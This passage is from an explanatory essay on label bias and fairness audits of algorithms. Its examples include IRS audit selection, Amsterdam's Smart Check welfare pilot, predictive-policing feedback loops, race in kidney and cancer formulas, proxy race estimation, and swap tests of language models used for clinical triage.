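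The test assumes that cases are assigned to judges roughly at random. It also assumes that, at any given predicted risk, the people lenient judges release are as risky on average as those strict judges release. If lenient judges were unusually good at judging risk from a defendant's manner, the algorithm's measured performance would partly reflect their skill. Kleinberg and colleagues looked for signs of this and concluded that it did not explain their result.

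The remedy is still partial, because even the most lenient judges detained 17.1 per cent of their defendants. The study's best-known estimates go further and cover an algorithm that makes every release decision. It would reduce missed court dates by about a quarter with no more people in jail, or cut the jail population by about 42 per cent with no more missed dates. To get these figures, the researchers assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar files, which would be wrong if judges acted on information outside the files, such as the sister's promise. They report broadly similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges might have seen, but I would put more weight on the comparison between judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, have since developed related methods to test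 whether officials improve on an algorithm when they override it.

### What random tax audits add

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, audits about one individual return in 190. It chooses nearly all of these because it suspects an error or wants to check a particular claim, so the results are a poor guide to everyone else's returns. But it also picks about 14,000 returns a year at random for research, and examiners check these almost line by line.

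Suppose a tax office receives 10,000 returns, audits the 100 that look most suspicious and finds errors in 60. It can't tell from these audits how many errors it missed. If it then audits 500 returns at random and finds errors in 50, it can estimate that about 1,000 of the 10,000 contain errors, give or take about 260. The random audits can also show what kinds of people make which errors, including people no inspector would have suspected. However, 450 people with correct returns have to go through an audit.

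*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The result is a range because the IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers had to estimate it from names and addresses. They combined about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 ordinary audits with 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014.

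Much of the disparity involves the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers that is larger for those with children. The IRS audits claimants at more than four times the rate of other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. In the researchers' main calculation, that higher rate of claiming accounts for only about a fifth of the gap. About 70 per cent comes from unequal audit rates among claimants, with Black claimants 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely as other claimants to be audited. Under other reasonable ways of dividing up the gap, that share ranges from 32 to 83 per cent.

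Perhaps Black claimants underreport more tax. Ordinary audits can't settle this, because they cover only the people whom the IRS already suspected. Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to fill in the missing term in a formula. For people of one race who underreport by a given amount:

audit rate = (share of audited people who underreport by that amount × the group's overall audit rate) ÷ share of the whole group who underreport by that amount

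If the IRS audits 3 per cent of a group and finds that 20 per cent of those audited underreported by more than $5,000, and random audits show that 10 per cent of the whole group did, then the audit rate for people who underreported by that much is 0.20 × 3 ÷ 0.10, or 6 per cent. The researchers did this calculation for both groups and found that Black claimants had a higher audit rate at every level of underreporting.

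### Two labels for the same tax returns

The IRS has said that its main programme for auditing these claimants looks for overclaimed credits. It could instead look for the total tax a person underreported, whether through credits, hidden income or false deductions. The random audits recorded both amounts, so the researchers could simulate each choice. They treated the randomly audited claimants as the whole population and selected the top 1.45 per cent, the actual audit rate for claimants. Some simulations ranked people by the true amounts, which no tax agency could know in advance. Others ranked them by the predictions of an algorithm that the researchers trained on the random audits, using largely the same information the IRS has.

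| How the audits are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Overclaimed credits, true amounts | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Total underreporting, true amounts | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Total underreporting, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |

Changing the label that the algorithm predicts from overclaimed credits to total underreporting reverses the disparity. It also raises the average unpaid tax found per audited return from $5,952 to $10,164.

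The two labels select for different errors. Of the returns with the largest overclaimed credits, 80 per cent wrongly claimed a child or other dependant. Such errors were more common among Black claimants (roughly 27 per cent) than among other claimants (roughly 16 per cent). Of the returns with the most underreporting in total, 86 per cent understated business income, often by enough to make a fairly well-off contractor look eligible for the credit. Such contractors are disproportionately not Black.

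The study doesn't establish why, but it points to the credit's rules and to lower marriage rates among Black Americans. A claimant must be related to the child in one of several specified ways and live with the child for more than half the year, so someone who helps raise an unmarried partner's child generally can't claim for that child. The heavy auditing of claimants goes back to a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration accepted tougher enforcement in return for Republicans' agreement to keep funding the credit.

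The label explains only part of the disparity. With overclaimed credits as the label, the gap is 1.08 percentage points when the true amounts are known and 1.75 when an algorithm has to predict them, so uneven prediction errors may add to the gap. For instance, the IRS uses birth records to check who a child's parents are, and the father's name is missing more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

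Ordinary audits would also make poor training data because the IRS conducts 94 per cent of claimants' audits by post and usually disallows the credit if it receives no reply. Black taxpayers are less likely to reply, and a missing reply doesn't prove that a claim was false. An algorithm trained on these results would partly learn to predict who replies to the IRS. The random audits are better for training, though even a line-by-line check can miss hidden income.

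Switching the label to total underreporting would raise the cost of auditing claimants almost tenfold, because those with substantial business income would make up 93 per cent of the audits instead of 3 per cent. Each of their audits costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. The extra tax detected would exceed the extra cost, but the IRS might have to carry out fewer audits at first.

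The IRS gave the researchers access to its data and told them about its selection methods, and one of its economists is a co-author. In September 2023 the IRS commissioner wrote to Senator Ron Wyden about the disparities. Elzayn and colleagues report that the agency planned to study whether it could check more business income by post. This could make the alternative cheaper, but the disparity in the table depends on what the agency chooses to predict. They add that Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits over other errors.

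### Welfare investigations in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

An office that doesn't check cases at random has to learn from the cases its investigators chose to examine. Two Dutch cities built algorithms to help decide which welfare claims to investigate, and journalists obtained unusually detailed information about both algorithms.

The consultancy Accenture built Rotterdam's welfare algorithm. Feathers (2023) writes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that officials accidentally sent reporters key information. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the algorithm ranked welfare recipients partly by their clothing and their fluency in Dutch, and it singled out unmarried mothers with migrant backgrounds. The city told the reporters that it had never tested for bias against vulnerable groups, and it stopped using the system after their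 investigation. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that officials could have seen the problem before using the algorithm by comparing its categories with the history of Dutch welfare.

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a system that would replace caseworkers in deciding which new applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. Smart Check gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefits. It did not use gender, nationality or age.

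Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained its welfare fraud algorithm on 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had chosen to investigate these applicants because they looked suspicious, and the label recorded whether an application had been "investigation worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation worthy, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

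The city then ran the algorithm on recent applications and had staff re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city judged fairness by the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. This was 17.7 per cent for applicants without Dutch nationality, compared with 13.7 per cent for Dutch applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

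Amsterdam chose this measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It can also be calculated from selective labels, because it requires only the number of people in each group and what investigators found when they checked those flagged. A false positive rate would also require knowing how many of the people who were not flagged had done nothing wrong, and the city had not fully investigated them.

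To remove the bias, the city changed the weight of each case in the training data. Among cases where an investigation had been justified, the city gave more weight to those involving Western nationals and less to those involving non-Western nationals. Among cases where an investigation had not been justified, the city did the reverse. The retrained algorithm wrongly flagged the two groups at almost the same rate. But the gap between parents and non-parents, which the city had not examined, grew wider.

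### Why Amsterdam stopped

The city wrote in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that Smart Check treated people more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it judged applications better than staff did. A council of welfare recipients and advocates had asked the city to drop the project, partly because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead in 2023 with a live pilot covering nearly 1,600 applications.

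Contrary to both of the city's expectations, Smart Check led to more investigations and was only about as good as caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. After the reweighting, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22 per cent more often than men. Before the reweighting, it had wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants and men more often.

How the training cases were selected probably explains the extra investigations. An algorithm that learns from a file in which half the people deserve an investigation will tend to score ordinary applicants too high. Lighthouse Reports points out that a higher threshold could have fixed this, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

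Some of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the algorithm wrongly flagged 108 of the men and 132 of the women. It would have wrongly flagged 22 per cent more women than men, but a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten even if both sexes were equally likely to be wrongly flagged. The project's manager wanted another year of testing. He also conceded that the city could not say for certain that the system wasn't discriminating, and in November 2023 the official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

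Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers. The city had found in its own tests that caseworkers, too, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others.

### Feedback in police patrols

If Amsterdam had retrained Smart Check on the results of its pilot, the algorithm's own selections would have determined who was in the new training data. Researchers have studied this kind of feedback loop most closely in software used to decide where police patrol. Officers record the crimes they come across, the software is trained on those records, and it then directs officers back to the places where they found crime.

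*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, and its colour marks which of two districts the crime was recorded in. Every day an officer draws a ball, patrols the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

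Suppose an officer finds a crime on 20 per cent of visits to district A and 30 per cent of visits to district B. District B then has 60 per cent of the crime and, by the researchers' standard, should get 60 per cent of the patrols. The urn starts with ten balls for each district, and police make 100 visits before updating it. In the first round they make 50 visits to each district and, on average, find 10 crimes in A and 15 in B. Adding a ball for each crime found brings the urn to 20 balls for A and 25 for B, so B gets 55.6 per cent of the next round's visits.

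| Round | Visits to B, all crimes added | Visits to B, with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 53.8% |
| 3 | 59.1% | 55.5% |
| 4 | 61.6% | 56.5% |
| 5 | 63.5% | 57.1% |

Without a correction, B's share passes 60 per cent in the fourth round and keeps rising. It exceeds 80 per cent after a hundred rounds and eventually approaches 100. If n is the number of balls for a district and λ is the chance of finding a crime on a visit there, the probability that the next ball belongs to B is:

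n_B λ_B / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

When B has 60 per cent of the balls, this comes to 0.18/0.26, or 69 per cent. The extra crime in B counts twice because officers go there more often and find more on each visit.

Even a small difference in crime rates, such as 10 and 11 per cent, means that the urn will eventually send every patrol to the district with the higher rate. If the rates are equal, the result depends on chance and on the starting records. If the urn starts with two balls for A and one for B, A ends up with two thirds of the patrols on average, although it has no more crime than B.

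### The correction and its limits

Police can correct the training data by discarding some of the crimes that officers find, with a larger share discarded in the district they visit more. If B gets 90 per cent of the patrols, police discard 90 per cent of the crimes they find there and 10 per cent of those they find in A. The remaining crimes are then in proportion to the true rates, and the right-hand column of the table moves towards 60 per cent. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled.

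Crimes that residents report also slow the loop, since they enter the records no matter where the police are. In the example, if reported and discovered crimes carry equal weight and residents report crime at its true rate, B's share of patrols settles at about 65 per cent, which is much better than 100 but still too high. To reach 60 per cent, police would have to apply the correction to the crimes they discover and stop giving less weight to reports from the district they didn't visit.

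Kristian Lum and William Isaac demonstrated the problem in 2016 by simulating what would happen if Oakland, California, used a commercial program called PredPol to look for drug crime. They used public health data to estimate where drug users lived, and found that the program kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods regardless of where the drug use was.

Ensign and colleagues compared two districts from the same data. The first had 609 recorded incidents and the second had 7, but the estimated rate of drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first, so it should have received 61 per cent of the patrols. When their urn model used only crimes that officers discovered, all the patrols went to the first district. When they simulated PredPol itself for a year, the split varied wildly between runs. With the correction, both the urn model and PredPol came close to the right split, although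 PredPol's results were still noisy.

The correction removes only the distortion that comes from where police go. It assumes that officers who visit a district find crime at the true rate and that residents report it at the true rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if either assumption is wrong.

Both studies are simulations. They show that the loop can keep reinforcing itself under stated conditions, but not how often it has done so in police forces that used the software. Real forces also respond to residents' calls, and commanders can ignore a prediction.

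In Amsterdam, the first version of Smart Check wrongly flagged men and foreigners, although the caseworkers whose decisions it learned from had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. This is a little evidence, from a real office but only one round of training, that an algorithm does not simply copy the bias of the people whose decisions it learns from.

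## Input variables and the categories used to compare groups

A developer who has to use a poor label can still choose the features. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that when the label is biased, adding a feature can improve predictions of the label but worsen predictions of the target. The usual advice to include every variable on file, because training will use the informative ones and give the useless ones little weight, can therefore fail.

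### When an extra feature does harm

Suppose police arrested two men twice each last year. The first lives in a district where police make an arrest for half of all offences, and the second in one where they do so for a tenth. The first man therefore probably committed about 4 offences and the second about 20. If people in both districts commit 10 offences a year on average, and a person's count next year tends to fall halfway between his count last year and that average, the first man will probably commit about 7 offences next year and the second about 15.

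| | Heavily policed district | Lightly policed district |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Likely offences last year | 4 | 20 |
| Expected offences next year | 7 | 15 |
| Expected arrests next year | 3.5 | 1.5 |

A score based only on past arrests rates the two men equally. Adding the district improves the forecast of arrests, but the score then rates the first man as more than twice as risky as the second, even though the second will probably commit twice as many offences. This is why data on policing did harm in the example that Mikhaeil and colleagues discuss.

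The theorem states how much harm to expect. Let X stand for the features a model already has, Z for the new one, and Y for the target. One model predicts the label from X alone and the other from X and Z, and each model's error is the average squared distance between its predictions and Y. Adding Z changes the error by:

(extra variation in the predictions) − 2 × (average covariance of the new predictions with Y, among people with the same X)

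Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The first term is the spread that Z adds to the predictions for people who previously looked alike. This spread increases the error unless the new predictions follow the target closely enough for the second term to outweigh the first. If the new predictions for these people are unrelated to the target, or move in the opposite direction, adding Z must increase the error.

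A simpler rule applies when the prediction changes linearly with Z. The developer should leave Z out if, among people with the same X, its correlation with the target is zero or has the opposite sign from its correlation with the label.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which both a person's behaviour and the level of policing in the neighbourhood affect arrests. The equations are in the appendix to the 2023 preprint by Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel. Every quantity has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so someone who predicted the average for everybody would have an error of 1. If neighbourhood has no relation to behaviour, and the other parameters take the researchers' value of 0.4, the equations give these errors:

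| Error in predicting | From past arrests | From past arrests and neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Future arrests | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Future behaviour | 0.98 | 1.14 |

The larger model predicts arrests better than the smaller one, but it predicts behaviour worse than using no model. It also ranks people less well, with a correlation of 0.03 between its predictions and their behaviour, compared with 0.16 for the smaller model.

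The simple rule misses some harmful features. The two correlations have opposite signs only when β, the strength of the relationship between neighbourhood and behaviour, is below about 0.09, but the larger model has the higher error until β reaches about 0.38.

If the label differs from the target only by random noise unrelated to the features, the usual advice to add more features is right. A developer therefore needs to know what kind of error the label contains. The developer can calculate a feature's correlation with the label from the file, but usually can't calculate its correlation with the target.

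The researchers demonstrated this on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. One model predicted re-arrest from age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. The data did not include actual offending, so the researchers simulated it under a range of assumptions about how the area relates to offending among people of the same age and arrest history. The model without the area predicted offending better if this relation was negative, and the model with it predicted better if the relation was positive enough. Choosing between these assumptions requires evidence from outside the arrest data. For speeding, for example, Cai and colleagues used the movement of people's phones to measure how fast they drove, and found that ticketing varied between neighbourhoods even after accounting for speed.

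For their second test, the researchers had a record of the target. They used the artificial patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues released with their study of the health-cost score, and trained two models to predict the following year's costs. One model used 150 predictors. The other used 128, all about current health, and left out past spending and demographic facts such as race, sex and age. The researchers then took the patients each model would enrol in a care programme and counted how many had at least three chronic diseases in the following year.

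The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size and also enrolled more Black patients. Because the researchers removed 22 predictors together, the test doesn't show whether past spending or the demographic facts did more to worsen the larger model's results. If developers can't afford to collect the true outcome for everyone, the researchers advise collecting it for a small sample and using that sample to choose the predictors.

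### Race in clinical formulas

Doctors have argued for years about whether medical formulas should use race as an input. The best-known case is kidney function, the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. Measuring it directly is complex and expensive, so doctors normally estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and facts such as age and sex. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* (2025) explains that a widely used 2009 formula also multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients.

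In the United States, patients start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated kidney function falls below about 20. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* (2024) describes how the multiplier could delay this for Black patients. If a white patient's blood test gives an estimate of 18, the waiting time begins. A Black patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test result gets an estimate of 20.9, so the waiting time doesn't begin until their kidney function declines further.

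In 2020 two American kidney organisations set up a task force, which recommended removing race from the calculation. According to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026), some people involved saw the removal as an unscientific concession, while others thought it was unscientific to record race as a yes-or-no entry. The national transplant network required a race-neutral formula from 27 July 2022.

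The evidence on accuracy differs between countries. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity* (2021) compared estimates with 1,888 direct measurements in the United Kingdom. The 2009 formula overestimated Black patients' kidney function by an average of 19.7 units with the race multiplier and 2.4 units without it.

An American study, *Analysis of Estimated and Measured Glomerular Filtration Rates* (2021), found no such problem. Among patients whose estimated function was below 45, the formula's estimates were on average 0.7 units too low for Black patients and 1.1 units too low for others. Among patients whose *measured* function was below 45, the estimates were too high by 4.0 units for Black patients and 3.2 units for others, so the difference between the groups was small in both cases. The overestimates are partly to be expected from any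 imperfect formula, because selecting people with low true values picks out many whose estimates happened to be too high.

The multiplier came from data on African Americans, which probably explains why it worked so much better for Black American patients than for Black British ones. This difference is invisible in data that record both groups only as "Black". In a later English study, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* (2026), dropping the multiplier did not significantly reduce accuracy for Black patients. But a 2021 replacement formula, refitted without race, was less accurate for Black patients than for white patients. The researchers found no evidence of such a difference in formulas that also use cystatin C, a second substance in the blood. Better measurement may therefore improve the formulas more than either keeping or removing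 race.

Cancer screening provides the opposite case. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States, 69 per cent of them Black. Doctors treat a family history of colorectal cancer as a warning sign. But patients can report a relative's cancer only if they know about it, and earlier studies had found that family histories are better known and documented for white patients.

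In this sample, 5.9 per cent of Black participants and 8.4 per cent of white participants reported a family history, although a slightly higher proportion of Black participants developed the cancer within ten years (1.5 against 1.3 per cent). A reported history raised the odds of cancer by 74 per cent among white participants and made no difference among Black participants. A formula without race has to use one figure for everybody, so it treats "no family history" as equally strong evidence of low risk in both groups.

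Zink and colleagues built one formula without race and another that included race and allowed the weight of family history to differ by race. The formula without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Black participants made up 66.1 per cent of the half of participants it rated at highest risk, compared with 74.4 per cent under the formula with race. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Given one person who would develop cancer and one who would not, the formula without race ranked the pair correctly 60.6 per cent of the time, and the formula with race did so 61.3 per cent of the time.

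Missing family histories probably account for only a small part of that change. In the second formula, Black participants without a reported history had 38 per cent higher odds of cancer than comparable white participants. Even if a tenth of them had an unreported history that raised their odds by 74 per cent, the group's average odds would rise by only about 7 per cent. The researchers point to screening, access to care and the environment as other likely causes. The adjustment corrects an error in the predictions, but it seems to stand in mostly for these other differences.

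In a study of 4,230 people who had already had colorectal cancer, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, also found that including race improved predictions for minority patients. Mhasawade and colleagues found that adding race to the health-cost score instead left Black patients worse off. Cancer diagnoses are a fairly good record of cancer, so race can make up for a weak feature, whereas costs are such a poor record of illness that adding race helps a model reproduce the label's error more exactly. A developer therefore has to know how both the feature and the label were produced before deciding whether to include race.

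### How an audit assigns people to groups

Whether or not a model uses race, an auditor who wants to compare racial groups needs a record of it, but may not know how that record was made. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) report that one of the ProPublica journalists, when asked, didn't know how Broward County had decided which defendants were Black or white. Police records of race may come from the person, from another state record or from an officer's impression. A person's recorded race can even differ between records in the same jurisdiction.

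Self-reported race also requires rules for assigning people to groups. In the cancer study, people could tick several boxes, and the researchers counted anyone who ticked "Black" as Black but counted people as white only if they ticked "white" alone. Broward County treated "Hispanic" as a race, whereas the US census treats it as a separate question. Each rule changes who is counted in the groups that an auditor compares.

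Often there is no record at all. American lenders, for example, generally may not ask about race except for mortgages. Regulators and companies then estimate it from a person's surname and address:

Pr(race | surname, area) ∝ Pr(race | surname) × Pr(area | race)

Suppose 60 per cent of people with a certain surname are white and 40 per cent are Black, and one neighbourhood is home to 1 in 5,000 of the state's white residents and 1 in 1,000 of its Black residents. Black residents are then five times as likely as white residents to live there, so the weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 5 = 2 for Black. Someone with that surname who lives there has a 2 / 2.6, or 77 per cent, chance of being Black. Analysts commonly assign each person to the most likely group.

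Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested this on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where voters report their race when they register. They used a version of the method that also draws on first names. Of the people it labelled Black, 74 per cent had described themselves as Black. Of all the voters who had described themselves as Black, it labelled only 65 per cent as Black and 32 per cent as white.

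The researchers then matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postal area. The table shows how much more per month Black voters would pay than white voters.

| Black–white gap in monthly premium | Self-reported race | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | $2.66 | $3.42 |
| Adjusted for age and sex | $2.55 | $3.26 |
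| Also adjusted for local income, poverty and unemployment | $1.74 | $2.27 |

Estimating race made the measured gap in premiums about 30 per cent too large. Labelling errors unrelated to premiums would have shrunk the gap, because they mix the groups. With such errors, people labelled Black would pay $2.08 more on average than truly white voters, and people labelled white would pay $0.37 more, so the apparent gap would be only $1.71.

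The mistakes are related to premiums because both depend on where people live. The method tends to assign people to whichever group predominates in their area, so it labels many Black voters in white areas as white. The estimated groups therefore live further apart than the real ones, which makes the gap in premiums between them look larger. For Asian and white voters, however, using the estimated groups shrank the unadjusted gap from $2.04 to $1.77. These figures come from one state and from standard quotes rather than real policies, so an auditor can't use them to correct results elsewhere. It is safer to report a range, as Elzayn and colleagues did for tax audits.

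Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, examined records of more than five million patients at American family practices, where staff often entered a patient's race long after the first visit, and later for some groups than for others. An audit run before race is recorded leaves these patients out. Within single practices, these omissions often made estimates of how common a condition was in a group wrong by ten percentage points or more. Estimating the missing entries from names and addresses did not reliably help.

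### Changing one phrase in a patient's file

In a *swap test*, an auditor changes only the name, race or sex in a case file, keeps the rest the same, and compares the outputs. The auditor does not need to find out anyone's race, because the auditor writes it into the file. Researchers have long sent employers matched job applications for the same purpose. The method suits language models because they accept any text as input.

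*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that a hospital can run on its own computers. Their task was triage, rating how urgently a patient needs care from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Each model rated 352 real records of children in an emergency department, then rated them again with one phrase added about, for example, the child's race, the family's insurance or the need for an interpreter. The models' instructions were to judge only the clinical facts and disregard details such as race, language, insurance and housing.

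The researchers excluded one model because its answers varied too much when they repeated the same question. The most stable of the other nine gave the same rating in 95 per cent of the tests that added a race or language. The largest, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in 47 per cent. MedGemma-27B-Text-IT, a model designed for medicine, did so in 28 per cent, and its rating changed by at least two levels in more than half of the tests.

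These figures compare ratings with those for a record that has no added phrase. Adding "White" or "English" also changes the ratings, so the figures are not yet evidence of unequal treatment between groups. Testing whether a model favours one group requires comparing the phrases with each other. The table shows this comparison for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, before and after the researchers trained it further on triage cases.

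| Phrase added | Original: less urgent | Original: more urgent | Retrained: less urgent | Retrained: more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 10.5% | 8.5% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| English-speaking | 14.2% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Homeless or unstable housing | 2.6% | 15.6% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

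Both races affected the original model's answers in much the same way. But the model tended to rate the same child as more urgent when the family needed an interpreter or had no stable home. A single rate of changed answers would not have shown this difference.

The retrained model was much steadier, but it still responded to added details. When the researchers added that the child was having a seizure, it raised the urgency in every case, while the original model did so in 86 per cent of cases. An auditor needs a check like this because a model that gave every child a 3 would pass any swap test.

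The result also depends on how the auditor asks the question. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.2, which of two patients should have priority for treatment when one had a slightly better chance of success. They then added a sentence about a social difference, such as income, sex or being a parent, and asked again. In one version the model could see its first answer, and in the other it started afresh.

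The added sentence had a measurably different effect in the two versions in 16 of 32 comparisons, where chance alone would produce one or two. In 11 of the 16, the shift towards the patient with the added trait was larger when the model's input included its earlier answer, and in the other 5 it was larger when the input left that answer out. A hospital that tests a model one question at a time may therefore learn little about how the model behaves in a longer conversation.

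### Models without a single label

Obermeyer and colleagues traced the fault in the health-cost score to what the developer had trained it to predict. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, points out that nobody can do this with a language model. Its developer trains it on many kinds of text and then on examples of good answers, and no column in that material represents how ill a patient is. An auditor can still compare the model's outputs with an independent record of the real population.

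Keough asked four models to answer a standard depression questionnaire as 120 kinds of people, defined by race, gender identity, income and relationship status. He compared 28,800 sets of answers with a national health survey. Nearly all the simulated patients with raised scores looked plausible individually, and 97.3 per cent of them satisfied a formal diagnostic rule. But as a population they were much too ill, with average scores 2.8 to 5.5 points too high on a 24-point scale in every group he could check.

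The errors also distorted the differences between groups. In the survey, Black adults scored 0.33 points higher than white adults. Adding Keough's average errors to the survey figures gives 7.01 for simulated Black patients and 7.15 for white ones, so the small gap reversed. Two of the four models kept the gap but made it smaller.

In this kind of audit, the question of data history applies to the benchmark. The average depression score in the survey rose from 2.98 for 2005–2018 to 3.97 for 2021–2023, partly because people had begun to enter their own answers instead of telling an interviewer. The models' errors were smaller when measured against the newer figures, but they did not disappear. Keough could not check the scores for transgender people because there was no national benchmark for them.

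Developers also have less control over the input variables when they use a language model. They can delete a column from a table, but a language model receives everything in the doctor's note. Telling the model to disregard a fact is less reliable than deleting it, since the triage models had this instruction and often changed their ratings anyway.

When a hospital retrains a language model for one task, the model again learns from labels. The retrained Qwen model learned mainly from about 117,000 cases that nurses had rated for urgency. Aljohani and colleagues cite several studies that found differences in such ratings by race, language and insurance, and acknowledge that their model may have inherited label bias. If nurses tend to write shorter notes for children whose parents speak little English, and rate these children as less urgent, a model can learn to give short notes a low urgency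 rating. Adding "needs an interpreter" to a finished note would not reveal this bias.

### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the reasoning behind such tests. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women. The overall gap arose because women more often applied to departments with many applicants for each place, and it vanished within departments.

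The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents the effect of sex on admission with a direct arrow and a second path through the choice of department. To isolate the direct arrow, an analyst imagines that everybody applies to mathematics, then changes only the sex on the form and compares the decisions. The calculation assumes that each arrow is a separate mechanism, which the analyst can change without affecting the others. Pearl and other theorists of causation call this *modularity*.

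Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that modularity fails for sex and race. Assuming modularity means treating sex as a trait like shoe size, which a person has and which then produces effects in the world. On their account, many of those supposed effects, such as the expectations that steer women towards some subjects, are part of the social position of being a woman. If all of this were taken away, the form would still have an "F" on it, but the letter would no longer mean what it means in our society. They argue that this meaning also makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong, and not just arbitrary treatment based on a physical feature. They think the same mistake affects most interpretations of the classic job-application studies.

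The objection is strong against reading a swap test as a measure of "the effect of race". When a Black child and a white child have identical hospital notes, their parents may still have waited for different reasons before seeking care, or a nurse may have asked them different questions. The test holds the notes fixed, so it does not measure how race may have affected what went into them.

But a swap test can support a narrower claim without assuming that race is a detachable trait. The test only requires changing a word in a file and leaving the rest the same. If a model rates a note as less urgent when someone adds "Black" than when someone adds "White", it treats two otherwise identical files unequally, whatever race is. A hospital can have good reason to forbid that. Aljohani and colleagues are similarly careful in calling any change in the rating "counterfactual sensitivity" and reserving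 "potential bias" for changes due to facts that should have no bearing on urgency.

Someone still has to decide which facts those are, and here Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right that the statistics depend on this social judgement. An ambulance crew's advance warning may be a good reason to see a child sooner. The need for an interpreter is harder to classify, because a nurse who can't question the parents might reasonably be more cautious.

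Failing a swap test is therefore much more informative than passing one. The health-cost score never used race, so changing a patient's race in the file would not have changed any scores. The score would have passed the test even though it ranked Black patients below white patients who were no sicker.

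## Whether a statistical audit can be enough

Researchers used statistical analysis to find the fault in the health-cost score, trace it to the label and test a repair. Several critics accept these results but think the analysis leaves out what matters most.

### Benjamin on the word "bias"

When *Science* published the health-risk study in October 2019, the same issue carried a response by the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, *Assessing risk, automating racism*. Benjamin praises the study for pinning down the mechanism, which outsiders can seldom do with a commercial product. Her objection is to how the study describes the cause. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

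1. Black patients cost less because the people and institutions that provide care valued them less, and so spent less on them.
2. Talk of a "biased algorithm" draws attention to the developer's choice of label.
3. A new label changes who gets a care manager, but not how much the health system spends on Black patients' ordinary care.
4. So a repaired algorithm can leave the discrimination in place while the problem appears to be solved.

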